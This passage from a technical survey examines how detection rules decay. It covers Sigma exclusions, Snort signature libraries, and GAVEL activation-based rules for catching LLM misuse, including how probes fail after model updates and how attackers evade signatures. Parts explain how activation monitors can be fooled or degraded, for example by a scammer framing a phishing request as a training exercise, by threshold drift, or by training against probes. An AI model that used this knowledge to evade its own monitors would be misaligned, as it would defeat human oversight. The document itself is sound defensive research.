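The exclusion was a sensible response to the upgrades, but it also suppresses alerts about the privileged intruder. Without it, an analyst might have investigated such an alert, and the team would have learned that machine accounts can't always be trusted. With no alert to investigate, nobody has a reason to reconsider whether to trust them. The rule still fires on deletions by ordinary users, so it appears to be working.

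Dhananjeyan and U propose this mechanism to explain why exclusions last so long. They estimate that 86.7 percent are still in force after three years. They did not measure the mechanism, but two patterns fit it. Maintainers make 76 percent of removals within an exclusion's first year. Exclusions also last just as long when a rule is the only one in the library that covers an attack technique as when other rules cover it too, though the first group had only 71 exclusions, too few to reveal a modest difference.

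A more ordinary explanation is that many exclusions are still correct. Defender may well still remove and restore its tasks, in which case the filter is still needed. Dhananjeyan and U acknowledge that nobody can tell from a rule's text whether an exclusion is wrong, because that depends on the network where the rule runs. Long survival is therefore evidence that nobody revisits exclusions, which is a weaker finding than that the rules are out of date.

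An exclusion does more harm if attackers can make their activity match it. Dhananjeyan and U classified 5,336 file names and paths used in exclusions. An unprivileged program could match 64.1 percent of them, usually just by using the right file name. Another 33 percent were protected system locations that an attacker would need elevated rights to write to. Sigma is public, so anyone can look up which names work. The study did not examine whether any attacker had done so.

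Some exclusions are also hard to spot in a rule's history. Another Sigma rule detects programs that read the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. In 2021 a maintainer added a fourth entry to the rule's list of programs to ignore. The number of conditions and the way they combined stayed the same, so a tool that compares only the structure of the two versions would find no narrowing. Of the 1,642 additions, 31 percent took this form.

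Anyone who installs a shared rule also gets its exclusions. One Sigma rule detects programs that load a component for handling shadow copies, the Windows backup snapshots that ransomware tampers with before encrypting files. In October 2022, its maintainers excluded everything in the Program Files folder and left a comment asking users to replace that folder with the specific programs they run. The placeholder was still there three and a half years later. A company that installs the rule without reading the comment exempts nearly all its installed software.

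The study covers one public library, which no single organisation runs exactly as published, and only one author checked the method. He labelled 120 revisions by hand and could not decide on 27. Among the decided cases, the program had classed 58 as new exclusions, and he confirmed 48 of them. At that rate, the true number of added exclusions would be about 1,360, although the ratio of additions to withdrawals should be less affected. Sigma's rules have also been gaining targets, so the ratio does not mean that Sigma as a whole detects less than it used to. In the labels that Long and Evans collected, 41 percent of Sigma revisions widened coverage and 30 percent reduced false positives.

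### Libraries that only grow

Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, used daily mailing list announcements to reconstruct how Emerging Threats, a major supplier of rules for Snort, changed its network signatures from the end of 2007 to September 2016. They collected 40,884 signatures. Their charts show many more additions than removals. They give no totals for either, but a later simulation required signatures that the supplier had added, kept in use for at least a week, and then removed within the period, and only 3,029 qualified.

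Katz and Livshits argue that defenders rarely retire a signature because they can't prove it is no longer needed. When an attack disappears from the traffic, counts of observed attacks don't show why. Attackers may have lost interest in it, in which case defenders can remove the signature. But they may have given up because the signature made the attack unprofitable, and then removing it would invite them back.

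Keeping every old signature can slow scanning. In tests on Snort, an antivirus scanner and an ad blocker, scanning time rose roughly in line with the number of signatures or rules. Old signatures can also keep raising false alarms long after the attacks they were written for have stopped.

In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied 130,000 rules from the records of a company that monitors hundreds of clients' networks, covering 2008 to 2021. Some rules were bought from two commercial suppliers and others were written in-house. The rulesets kept growing, apart from periodic purges in some. Around 23 percent of rules had their detection criteria changed while in use, but most rules never changed, and most never raised an alert.

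Interviews with seven of the company's analysts and rule developers suggest why. They said they revised the in-house rules either when they had no other work or when a rule fired more often than they could accept. Nobody has cause to examine a rule that never fires, whether the attack has disappeared or the rule no longer detects it. Their accounts support Dhananjeyan and U's explanation for exclusions.

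The suppliers' rulesets had almost nothing in common, either in their detection conditions or in the addresses and other indicators they contained. This comparison is between makers of rules, as the client organisations were not choosing rules independently. Vermeer and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Gashi and Asad of Snort's official rules with those of Emerging Threats, in which only 1 percent of rules had matching content. The alerts from the two sources hardly overlapped either, so the suppliers were probably detecting different things rather than describing the same things in different words. That is a good reason to buy both, but it also means that a merged library is almost as large as the sum of the two.

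### What carries over to activation rules

With no long-running library of activation rules to measure, the predictions below are inferences from the way GAVEL works.

The shared half of GAVEL looks likely to be abandoned, because people can copy it as freely as YARA rules and one research group wrote all the founding elements. In the main text of their paper, Rozenfeld and colleagues describe how members would contribute and reuse rules, but not who would own a rule or when it would expire. Adopting someone else's correction also takes more work than with Snort. If a contributor improves the example sentences for an element, each model owner has to retrain before the improvement takes effect. Some owners will put this off, so outdated detectors could stay in service even if the library is well maintained. A corrected formula that uses existing elements doesn't require retraining.

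Narrowing could take several forms. The most visible is a NOT clause. None of the nine published rules has one yet, but those rules are new and their authors tested them on prepared conversations. In Sigma, the median rule was 492 days old when it received an exclusion. Suppose that the phishing rule keeps interrupting a company's security staff, who write mock phishing emails to train their colleagues. The obvious fix is a new element for security training, here called c24:

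$$c_8 \land (c_2 \lor c_6 \lor c_{20}) \land \lnot c_{24}$$

A scammer could now try telling the model that the email is for a training exercise. A third of Sigma's path exclusions require an attacker to gain elevated rights first, but a conversation has no equivalent of a protected folder because the user chooses every word of the request. The exclusion would be safer if it depended on something the user can't write, such as a verified staff account, but GAVEL's formulas contain only cognitive elements. Just mentioning training might not activate c24 strongly enough, which would be easy to test.

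A raised threshold has much the same effect as an exclusion and leaves less of a trace. In the invented phishing email from the previous section, the probability of c8, "create content", peaked at 0.91. An owner who is tired of false alarms about newsletters might raise the threshold for c8 from 0.5 to 0.92. The phishing rule could then never fire on that email, whatever else the email contained. The three other rules that depend on c8 would become less sensitive too. In general, if an owner raises the threshold for element *c* from $\tau$ to $\tau'$, the element no longer counts as present in any conversation where

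$$\tau \le \max_t P_t(c) < \tau'$$

Here $P_t(c)$ is the element's probability at token *t*. A Sigma filter describes in words the accounts it exempts, so reviewers can argue about it, but no such description exists for the conversations in this band. GAVEL also keeps thresholds locally, so a change to one would not appear in the shared library's history. Dhananjeyan and U could count exclusions because each was an edit to a public file. A repeat of their study on activation rules would miss all such threshold-based exclusions unless the owners had logged their threshold changes and agreed to publish them.

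Editing the example sentences could also narrow a rule. A contributor might delete the sentences that seem to cause false alarms. After retraining, the element would cover less, even though every formula that used it stayed the same. This resembles the Sigma maintainer's extra entry in the LSASS list, except that the effect of the edit depends on the model and can't be determined from the text alone.

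After any of these changes, a conversation that no longer raises an alert no longer prompts a review. But GAVEL's classifier computes its probabilities whether or not a rule fires, so an owner could record which conversations would have triggered a rule without its NOT clause or at its old threshold, and have someone read a sample. This would take little extra computing, but it might take a lot of staff time, since most of those conversations would be the false alarms the owner was trying to get rid of.

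Example sentences will also date. The sentences for "payment tools" describe the payment methods that GPT-4.1 thought of when the team generated them, and scammers move to new ones. There is some reason to expect this to matter less than it does for byte signatures. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained their detector on English sentences and tested it on four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin, where it caught between 86 and 98 percent of harmful conversations, about as many as in English. If an element still works in another language, it can probably cope with a new payment app, provided that the model knows what the app is. (A change of model brings problems of its own.)

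The results in other languages are less reassuring about scams that use a new story. GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires both a threat and the topic of taxation. If scammers promise people a refund instead of threatening them with arrest, the rule could miss the scam even though the sentences for both elements were still good. Someone would have to notice this and rewrite the formula, though the rewrite itself would be quick.

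Maintainers will probably be just as reluctant to delete old activation rules as old intrusion detection signatures. If a romance scam disappears from a company's conversations, the company can't tell whether scammers have dropped it or moved to a model without the rule. Keeping every rule would have different drawbacks, though. Formulas take almost no time to evaluate, so thousands of old ones would hardly slow the model. Elements are a bigger concern because they share a classifier, and each training sentence counts as an example of one element and a counterexample of all the others.

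If one contributor has published "threaten" and another adds "intimidate" with an equal number of very similar sentences, half of the sentences would train the classifier to label a threat as "threaten" and not "intimidate", and the other half would train it to do the opposite. If it could not tell the two sets apart, its best estimate for each element would be 0.5, even for an unmistakable threat. Near-duplicates could therefore make GAVEL's detectors worse, whereas they only make Snort slower. The automated rule-writing tool that the team released can consult existing elements to reduce such duplication, but no one has tested whether that is enough for a large library with many contributors.

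### Remedies with and without evidence

Dhananjeyan and U recommend giving every exclusion an expiry or review date, so that keeping it requires a decision. Nobody has tested this. The nearest evidence is a simulation by Katz and Livshits, in which the system kept old signatures but applied them to a smaller share of traffic as the corresponding attacks became rare. Their design allows a minimum rate, so that the system can keep some chance of noticing an attack that returns. False positives fell by about 20 percent, although the system missed some attacks. But Katz and Livshits used artificial traffic and assumed that each attack would fade along a smooth curve, the condition under which retiring a signature is safest.

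The evidence about tests is better, but mixed. The YARA benchmark shows that running rules on real files exposes faults that a text check misses. However, Teuwen, Zambon and Allodi (2026) found in *How It's Made* that passing a test is weak evidence of how a rule handles cases outside it. In their workshops, 60 participants, mostly cybersecurity students, wrote 3,146 valid rules for Suricata, a network detection system whose rules closely resemble Snort's. Participants could check their rules against a few recordings of attacks and harmless traffic. The researchers then also scored the rules on hidden recordings, which tended to be newer or to come from rarer systems.

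In one task, the participants had to detect a web server that was leaking its configuration. They saw a leak from the oldest version of the server's software. The 23 other recordings were hidden from them and included newer versions, disguised requests and harmless look-alikes. Across all the tasks, the average participant's rules caught 59 percent of the attacks, and three professionals' rules caught 65 percent. After a rule passed the visible tests, further work on it did not reliably improve its results on the hidden tests and sometimes made them worse.

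A regression test reruns old cases after every change to check that they still work. For an activation library, it could include harmful conversations that mention an excluded subject, such as a real phishing attempt presented as training. These would expose an overly broad exclusion as soon as somebody proposed it. The test would not reveal that scammers had changed their methods unless members kept adding new conversations. The workshops lasted two hours each, so they offer no direct evidence on whether regression tests slow how rules age over years.

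The case for named owners rests on comparisons between in-house and bought rules. Vermeer and colleagues found that the monitoring company updated its own rules more often than the suppliers updated theirs, and attribute a higher rate of incident detection to this. NCC Group's summary of the research, *Ruling the rules*, identifies the company as Fox-IT and adds that its own rules were more precise than the commercial ones. Security operations centres, the teams that investigate alerts, commonly switch off noisy rules that come from outside, and Teuwen and colleagues note that reports of false positives seldom lead anyone to rework the rule. But Fox-IT also wrote its rules for the networks it was watching, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of having an owner from that of tailoring rules to the network.

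Sigma's exclusions accumulated even though it has known authors and active maintainers. Dhananjeyan and U point out that adding an exclusion is someone's job when the noise appears, but nobody is responsible for removing it. *Alert Alchemy*, a study based on interviews with 17 network-monitoring professionals, found that the number of alerts and false positives was among the main factors that guided how teams managed their rules. An owner who hears mostly about false alarms will mostly narrow the rule. To do better, the owner of an activation rule would need examples of what the rule missed, and those would be in the private conversations of other companies' users.

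## What happens to activation rules when the model changes

A detector trained on one model's activations can lose accuracy or become useless when the owner fine-tunes that model, installs a new version or switches to a competitor's, because activations have meaning only inside the model that produced them. By contrast, signatures match bytes, which mean the same thing on every computer, and nearly all old YARA rules still work in the rewritten engine.

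Training does not give fixed roles to the positions in a model's list of activations. Suppose two models hold exactly the same information about a text, but the second stores it along different axes. Where the first model has activations $x$, the second has $Qx$, with $Q$ a rotation. A probe with weights $w$ scores the text as $w^\top x$ on the first model. On the second it computes $w^\top Qx$, which may have nothing to do with the concept. The correct weights there would be $Qw$, because

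$$(Qw)^\top (Qx) = w^\top x.$$

Nobody knows $Q$ in advance, and real models differ by more than a rotation. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) copied probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The two models have the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length, so a probe from one runs on the other without an error, but the copied probes did no better than chance.

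### Rebuilding a rule on another model

GAVEL avoids this problem by sharing only text, so each owner has to build the detector. For a new model, the owner has the model revise 6,900 sentences, 300 for each of 23 elements, and records its activations as it does so. The owner then trains the classifier and sets the thresholds. The owner also has to choose which layers to use. Rozenfeld and colleagues trained their classifier on four blocks of Mistral's layers before settling on layers 13 to 26, and a model with a different depth would need its own search.

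The activations for "threaten" come from the model's reply when the owner asks it to revise a threatening sentence. A new model with stricter safety training might refuse, and the classifier could then learn "threaten" from polite refusals without anyone noticing. This is a guess, but an owner could check it by reading a sample of the replies.

Rozenfeld and colleagues carried out the rebuilding process on Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4B, and report that the same texts and rules protected all four against the same kinds of misuse. Smaller or weaker models sometimes gave noisier activations, but they say the rules compensated by acting as an ensemble, in which several weak signals support each other. That is plausible when a rule accepts any of several elements, as the romance scam rule does with its eight kinds of request. But when a rule requires a particular element, noise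 in that element directly affects the result.

In the Spanish and Mandarin tests, results varied with the kind of misuse. Mistral's English-trained detector caught 97 percent of tax scams in Spanish and 98 percent in Mandarin, compared with 86 percent in English. For phishing, it caught 95 percent in both Spanish and English, but 86 percent in Mandarin. False positive rates never exceeded 2 percent.

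These results about the shared half of GAVEL are encouraging. The language test changed the text but kept the same model and detector, while the test on four models rebuilt the detector for each one. Neither test ran an existing detector on a changed model, which is what happens when an owner updates the model without rebuilding the detector.

### Old probes on updated models

Duan (2026) ran that experiment with simple probes in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* The probes were trained on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, frozen, and then applied to updated versions of the same models. They were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model ought to refuse. The study made 2,520 comparisons across layers, updates and repeated training runs.

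Quantisation, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in under 4 percent of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small addition to the weights, did so in 43 percent of cases, and fine-tuning a quantised model did so in 54 percent. About one in seven probes on fine-tuned models ended with an AUROC below 0.70, which Duan counts as unusable.

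Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for the refusal probes. Duan suggests that such a narrow concept may occupy directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to handle personal data differently, which probably made this result worse. "Personal information" is also one of GAVEL's elements. If it stopped working, the e-commerce scam rule would fail because it requires that element, but the phishing rule could still fire on one of its alternatives.

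The updated model usually still contained the information the probe needed. In 42 cases Duan trained a new probe on the updated model, and the median new probe recovered 98 percent of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired old probes without labels or retraining, by running the same prompts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked for all 111 probes that needed repair, by a lenient standard that required a probe only to recover half the lost AUROC or get back above 0.70.

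Refitting a probe does not always recover so much. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss.

An owner could cause a larger shift by penalising the model during training whenever the detector fires. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes refitted after this kind of training were as much as 90 degrees away from the original direction, an angle at which the old weights are useless. Only a probe fitted to the changed activations could still detect the harmful content.

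*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. He then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model: the developer's chat model and a version trained on reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test set. A probe responds only to movement along its own weights, and part of the rotation was apparently in other directions.

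Several differences could explain why Duan's probes fared worse. Tsatsos chose a good layer for each model, while Duan tested six fixed layers, some perhaps poorly chosen. Duan also read only the last token's activations, while Tsatsos averaged those of the last eight tokens. Nobody has yet varied these choices one at a time. Under either result, a detector's owner has to test it on the updated model, because the angle of rotation did not predict which probes lost accuracy.

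### Why the threshold can fail while the AUROC holds

Even a probe that ranks texts as well as before can give very different alarms. Suppose the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. With a threshold $T$, the false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{T-\mu}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. An owner who wants a rate of 1 percent sets $T$ about 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the threshold is only 1.03 above the new mean, and the rate jumps to 15 percent. Harmful texts have moved up by the same amount, so they still rank above harmless ones and the AUROC is unchanged.

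Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found a shift of about this size. When Mistral-7B went from base model to chat model, a frozen probe's false positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 percent, while its AUROC fell by 0.0058. Across 18 such comparisons on 16 updates, the false positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by at least half in one, and changed less in the other seven.

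The drop in false positives was the more dangerous outcome because the share of harmful prompts the probe caught also fell, from 74 percent on version 0.1 of Mistral's chat model to 37 percent on version 0.2. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973, so a team that checked only AUROC would have thought the probe still worked.

The ten increases are limited evidence for owners of chat models. Most came from updates that turned a base model into a chat model, a change few companies would make to a deployed model. In the second half of the study, which mostly covered updates to models already tuned for chat, three of nine comparisons crossed the limits. The prompt format and the method of averaging tokens also differed between the halves, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the improvement to the kind of update.

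Their own fine-tunes of Mistral-7B gave worse results. The false positive rate at the worst-affected layer was 1.6 times its target after 25 steps of training on general instructions, and 21 times its target after 25 steps on a safety dataset. Safety training may therefore raise a monitor's false positive rate more than ordinary customisation does.

The repair is simple if the owner has kept some harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold at the score that only 1 percent exceeded. This brought the false positive rate to within 2 percent of its target, on average, in all nine comparisons where they tried it. Resetting the threshold doesn't guarantee that detection also recovers. In the Mistral example, the probe caught 35 percent of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 40 percent before the update.

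A rule in GAVEL combines several thresholds, which makes its failures harder to predict. If scores for "create content" drift upward until almost every conversation passes, the phishing rule will fire on almost any conversation that contains a request to click, a request to provide something, or any personal information. If those scores drift downward, four of the nine rules stop firing. An element counts as present when a single token anywhere in the window passes its threshold, so even a small upward drift has many chances to push a token over. Shire and Kim saw the same threshold failures in a small nonlinear probe, but GAVEL's recurrent classifier has not had a comparable test.

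The need to reset thresholds after each update is one more reason for a shared library to distribute harmless conversations along with its rules.

Applied to GAVEL, the experiments suggest the following division of work. It is an inference from simple probes, not a tested procedure.

| Change | Texts and formulas | Classifier | Layers | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | Keep | Keep after a spot check | Keep | Check |
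| Fine-tuning | Keep | Test, and retrain if accuracy has fallen | Keep at first | Reset |
| New version | Keep | Test, and expect to retrain | Check | Reset |
| Different model | Keep | Retrain | Search again | Reset |

### Translating a probe instead of rebuilding it

Researchers have also tried to transfer trained probes to unrelated models. If this works, a library could share trained detectors as well as texts.

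Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran neutral sentences through two models and fitted a linear map $M$ that estimates model A's activations from model B's:

$$x_A \approx M x_B + b.$$

Substituting this into the probe's score gives $w^\top x_A \approx (M^\top w)^\top x_B + w^\top b$, so the translated probe has weights $M^\top w$. Fitting $M$ and $b$ uses no examples of the concept. In tests with truthfulness and sentiment probes on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, the translated probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) had earlier mapped a probe from a 70-million-parameter model to a 160-million-parameter one, where it was about as accurate as a probe trained on the larger model.

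Each such map belongs to one pair of models. Bakker and Louizos avoid pairwise maps by describing every text through its relation to a fixed set of 300 or 600 reference texts, which they call anchors. They measure the angle between the activations for the new text and those for each anchor:

$$r_i = \arccos\left(\frac{g(x)\cdot g(a_i)}{\lVert g(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(a_i)\rVert}\right)$$

Here $g(x)$ joins the activations from all the model's layers, and $a_i$ is the $i$-th anchor. Models of any size produce lists of the same length, and a given position refers to the same anchor in every list. After running the anchors through the model once, a new owner can use the shared probe without labelled examples.

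On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85 percent of their performance above chance. For unsafe conversations in one dataset, the AUROC was 0.86, compared with 0.95 for a probe trained on the same model. On three models from outside the original group, the results depended on the task. Probes that predicted the correct answers to trivia questions transferred at least as well as they had within the group. On unsafe conversations, the AUROC was only 0.79 for OLMo-3-7B, 0.63 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.58 for GPT-OSS-20B, though these figures are uncertain because the newer models produced few unsafe replies. Transfer to GPT-OSS also failed for predicting whether a maths solution would be correct, with an AUROC of 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the model's activations contained information that the shared probe did not pick up.

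Anchors would suit a community library well because they are text that anyone can copy. But an owner can't tell in advance whether transfer will work, and finding out requires the labelled examples that transfer was meant to make unnecessary. At a false positive rate of 10 percent, the losses in detection were also larger than you would expect from the AUROC. Translated probes look more useful as a stopgap when a new model arrives than as a replacement for rebuilding.

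### A scan for missing structure

Google offers a quicker check with AMS, an open-source scanner for downloaded models. According to Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), the tool runs the model on pairs of prompts, one with harmful content and one without. It takes activations from a layer 35 to 40 percent of the way through the model, finds the direction that separates the two groups, and reports the gap between them in standard deviations. A scan takes 10 to 40 seconds.

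| Model | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chat models with ordinary safety training | 3.8 to 8.4 |
| "Abliterated" models, edited to stop them from refusing | 3.3 |
| "Uncensored" fine-tunes | 1.1 to 1.3 |
| Base models | 0.69 |

Quantisation changed the separation by less than 5 percent, in line with Duan's finding that it does little harm to probes. AMS can also compare a model with a stored fingerprint of the official version, which would let the owner of an activation library detect that someone has supplied a different model from the one the detector was built on.

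A low AMS score is a good reason to distrust an existing detector, but a new one may still be possible, since Tsatsos trained probes on base models that separated safe from unsafe prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. A high score doesn't show that a particular rule still works, because AMS measures only three or four broad concepts, such as harmful content and refusal. A model could pass the scan after a fine-tune that had displaced the "payment tools" concept or moved a threshold.

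### When the model stays the same and the traffic changes

Even when the model stays the same, detectors can fail if users start sending different material. Kramár and colleagues trained their Gemini probes on short prompts and tested some of them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which a request for help with a cyberattack was surrounded by large amounts of code. A probe that averages its scores across tokens missed 14 percent of attacks in short prompts and 99 percent in long ones. If 500 tokens out of 900,000 each score ten points above the rest, the average rises by less than 0.006, so the probe misses the attack.

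Taking the highest score instead of the average solved that problem but caused more false alarms. One such probe missed only 0.4 percent of long attacks but fired on 7.8 percent of harmless long prompts, because any one of a million tokens could trigger it. The team selected a design that averages scores within windows of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. It missed 3 percent of long attacks and fired on 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts. Training an older design directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

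GAVEL's presence vector works like the highest-score design, because one token is enough to mark an element as present. Dilution should therefore not be a problem, but false alarms in long conversations might be. Its main test conversations had at most 18 exchanges. Its false positive rate also appears to depend on the traffic. With Mistral-7B, the rules fired on 8.8 percent of conversations from UltraChat, a general chat dataset, and 0.8 percent from DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues.

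Thresholds are also sensitive to such changes. Tsatsos set one that caught 90 percent of unsafe prompts in his training dataset. With the same model and probe, it caught between 19 and 34 percent of those from another benchmark. A contributor who publishes recommended thresholds is therefore assuming that other people's users will send prompts similar to the ones used to set them.

### Sigma's translations and who checks them

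Sigma, the nearest precedent, also requires each site to translate the shared rules, in its case into the query language of the local log system. One Sigma rule looks for `certutil`, a Windows tool that attackers can misuse to encode stolen files. In simplified form:

```
log source: process creation, Windows
program:    Image ends with "\certutil.exe"
            OR OriginalFileName is "CertUtil.exe"
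command:    CommandLine contains "-encode"
condition:  program AND command
```

The local log system may use another name for `CommandLine` or may not record command lines at all. If it doesn't record them, the converted query can run without an error and never find anything. `CommandLine` serves roughly the same purpose in Sigma as "threaten" does in GAVEL. Each is an agreed name that every site must map to its own data.

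The connection between a Sigma rule and the log records is much easier to check. An administrator can open a log record and see whether the field holds the command, but nobody can see a threat by reading an activation record. Dhananjeyan and U point out that a Sigma rule's text fully determines whether a record raises an alert, whereas for an activation rule, that depends on the classifier.

Authors label Sigma rules with techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour, but no process checks the labels against the rules. Dhananjeyan and U found a rule for failed attempts to access the Windows service database labelled "Application Window Discovery", which is a different behaviour. If readable rules can carry the wrong label for years, a library of activation rules can't rely on its members to notice when a rebuilt "threaten" means something else.

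A standard set of test conversations would help. The library could require each owner to publish a rebuilt detector's true and false positive rates on this set, both for each element and for each rule, because errors in two elements can hide each other. But detectors with the same rates can still flag different conversations. If two detectors each catch 95 of 100 harmful conversations, each may catch all five that the other misses, so they would disagree on ten. Comparing their alerts on each conversation would reveal this. The old detector could serve as the reference if the owner kept the old model long enough to run both.

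It is harder to decide who should check the rebuilt rules. Rule authors know what they meant but usually have no access to other companies' models. Model owners have access, but also a reason to accept a rebuild that passes quickly. An outside auditor could run secret test conversations that owners can't tune their thresholds to, but would need to return after every update that might change the activations. In GAVEL's workflow, the model owner does the rebuilding and nobody else is assigned to approve it.

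## How attackers produce variants that rules miss

Rules go out of date even when nobody is trying to defeat them. Attackers also look for changes that keep an attack working but stop it from matching a rule, and they have usually found some when the rules were exact patterns. Activation rules would do better only if such changes are harder to make when a rule responds to what a text means.

### Viruses that rewrote themselves

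Virus writers began to disguise their code in the late 1980s. According to Securelist, the research site of the antivirus company Kaspersky, the first virus to defend itself was Cascade, which encrypted part of its code. Each copy looked different except for one piece that stayed the same, which made the virus detectable.

In encrypted viruses, that piece was the short routine that decrypted the rest. Nachenberg writes that most such routines contained at least 10 to 15 distinctive bytes. That was enough for a signature, but short signatures are more likely to match a harmless program by chance. Antivirus companies therefore had the scanner try to decrypt the suspected virus after a match and check the result. This often worked because most of these viruses used simple encryption.

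Chameleon, the first polymorphic virus, appeared two years after Cascade and varied the decryption routine as well. Nachenberg says that the more complex polymorphic viruses could generate billions of billions of billions of different routines, so analysts could not list them all.

At first, companies wrote a separate detection program for each difficult virus. Each one took a trained researcher days or months to write. The programs also slowed the scanner and often mistook legitimate software for a virus.

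Emulation worked better than earlier methods because the scanner ran the suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no damage, and let the virus decrypt itself. The decrypted body was the same in every copy, so an ordinary signature could find it. Researchers could add detection for a new polymorphic virus in minutes or hours, but each scan took longer. Most files are clean, and a scanner can't tell when it has run a clean file for long enough. Nachenberg calculates that running each program for five minutes would catch almost every polymorphic virus but take longer than any user would tolerate, while stopping after 15 instructions would miss some viruses.

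Emulation also worked only if there was a fixed virus body to find. Virus writers responded with metamorphic viruses, which change their code so thoroughly that it differs between copies even after decryption, as Beaucamps explains in *Advanced Metamorphic Techniques in Computer Viruses*.

Another answer was to loosen the signatures. Aickelin and colleagues wrote a program that takes a Snort rule with, for example, four conditions and adds four more rules, each requiring a different condition to fail and the other three to hold. It also replaces the characters of a search string with a wildcard, one at a time, so a string of 20 characters gives 20 more rules. The new rules caught variants that the originals had missed, but they risked so many false alerts that the team built a tool to find the rules most prone to them.

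Activation rules would be harder to loosen because they have so few conditions. GAVEL's rule for tax scams requires a threat and the topic of taxation. Without the threat condition, it would fire on anyone who asked for help with a tax return.

Defenders could also ignore the code and watch what a program does. But viruses use the same system services as legitimate software, so someone has to define which uses are legitimate. According to Symantec's *Hunting for Metamorphic*, products that blocked suspicious behaviour or checked files for changes never became as popular as scanners.

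### Cohen's proof

Cohen (1984) proved in *Cure of Computer Viruses* that no program can correctly separate all viruses from all other programs, so no scanner could have permanently ended the contest between virus writers and defenders.

Suppose that someone had a perfect detector, D. A programmer could then write a program, CV, that runs D on CV itself and does the opposite of what D predicts:

$$\text{CV infects other programs} \iff D(\text{CV}) = \text{"not a virus"}$$

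If D classifies CV as a virus, CV does nothing and is therefore harmless. If D classifies it as harmless, CV infects other programs. D is wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Cohen extended the result to detection by behaviour. A compiler, which turns source code into a working program, is a virus by his definition because it can compile a new version of itself. It compiles itself only when given certain inputs, so to predict its behaviour, a detector would have to recognise those inputs by their appearance. Cohen had just shown that problem to be unsolvable.

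The proof applies only to detectors that never make a mistake. A scanner that flagged every program would catch every virus but make the computer unusable. Cohen was willing to accept some false alarms and some misses to catch most viruses. Evans (2017) likewise argues in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that the result is no reason to give up on methods that work well in practice.

Activation rules mostly escape Cohen's proof because they classify a finite conversation and don't have to predict what an arbitrary program will do. A rule that had to decide whether code written by the model was a virus would still face Cohen's problem. Cohen also made a more practical point that does apply to activation rules, which is that attackers can find a way around any particular detector, even though defenders can find a way to detect any particular virus.

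### The limits of learning from an attacker's samples

In the 2000s, researchers built systems that wrote signatures automatically by comparing malicious traffic with normal traffic. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) noted that the first of these systems worked very well against attackers who did not adapt, but that wide use would give attackers a reason to adapt.

*Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries* (Venkataraman, Blum and Song, 2008) proves how many mistakes an adaptive attacker can force a signature-learning system to make. In its model, the true signature consists of *n* byte patterns that must all be present. The attacker adds decoys so that the system has *r* equally plausible candidates for each pattern, and therefore $r^n$ possible signatures. The attacker also chooses the samples, which the system classifies one at a time, learning the correct answer after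 each.

To see where the bound comes from, take a sample that contains half the candidates for one pattern and all the candidates for the others. It is malicious only if the true pattern is in that half. The system has no way of knowing, so in the worst case it guesses wrong, and all it learns is which half to keep. Getting from *r* candidates to one takes $\log_2 r$ such mistakes. With *n* patterns, the attacker can therefore force at least

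$$n \log_2 r$$

mistakes. The table gives the bounds for a signature of ten patterns with 16 candidates each.

| System | Lower bound | For *n* = 10, *r* = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no random choices | $n \log_2 r$ | 40 mistakes |
| Makes random choices | $\tfrac{1}{2}\, n \log_2 r$ | 20 mistakes on average |
| May never raise a false alarm | $n(r-1)$ | 150 missed attacks |
| May never miss an attack | $r^n - 1$ | About 1.1 trillion false alarms |

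There are so many false alarms because harmless samples carry little information. A harmless sample shows only that at least one true pattern is missing, whereas a malicious sample must contain every true pattern, which rules out many candidates at once.

Most of the assumptions favour the defender. The system always receives the correct answer and may use any kind of signature. The attacker knows which algorithm the system uses but not necessarily how its owner has tuned it. The attacker also can't change the true signature partway through, so the system learns from each mistake and eventually gets the signature right. If the attacker could change it, the system might never get it right.

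The bound is much weaker for attacks that look unlike normal traffic, if the system only has to be right about attacks and regularly occurring traffic. If only half of the true patterns ever appear together in normal traffic, the bound for linear separators, a common family of classifiers, falls to $\log_2 r$, which in the example is four mistakes instead of 40.

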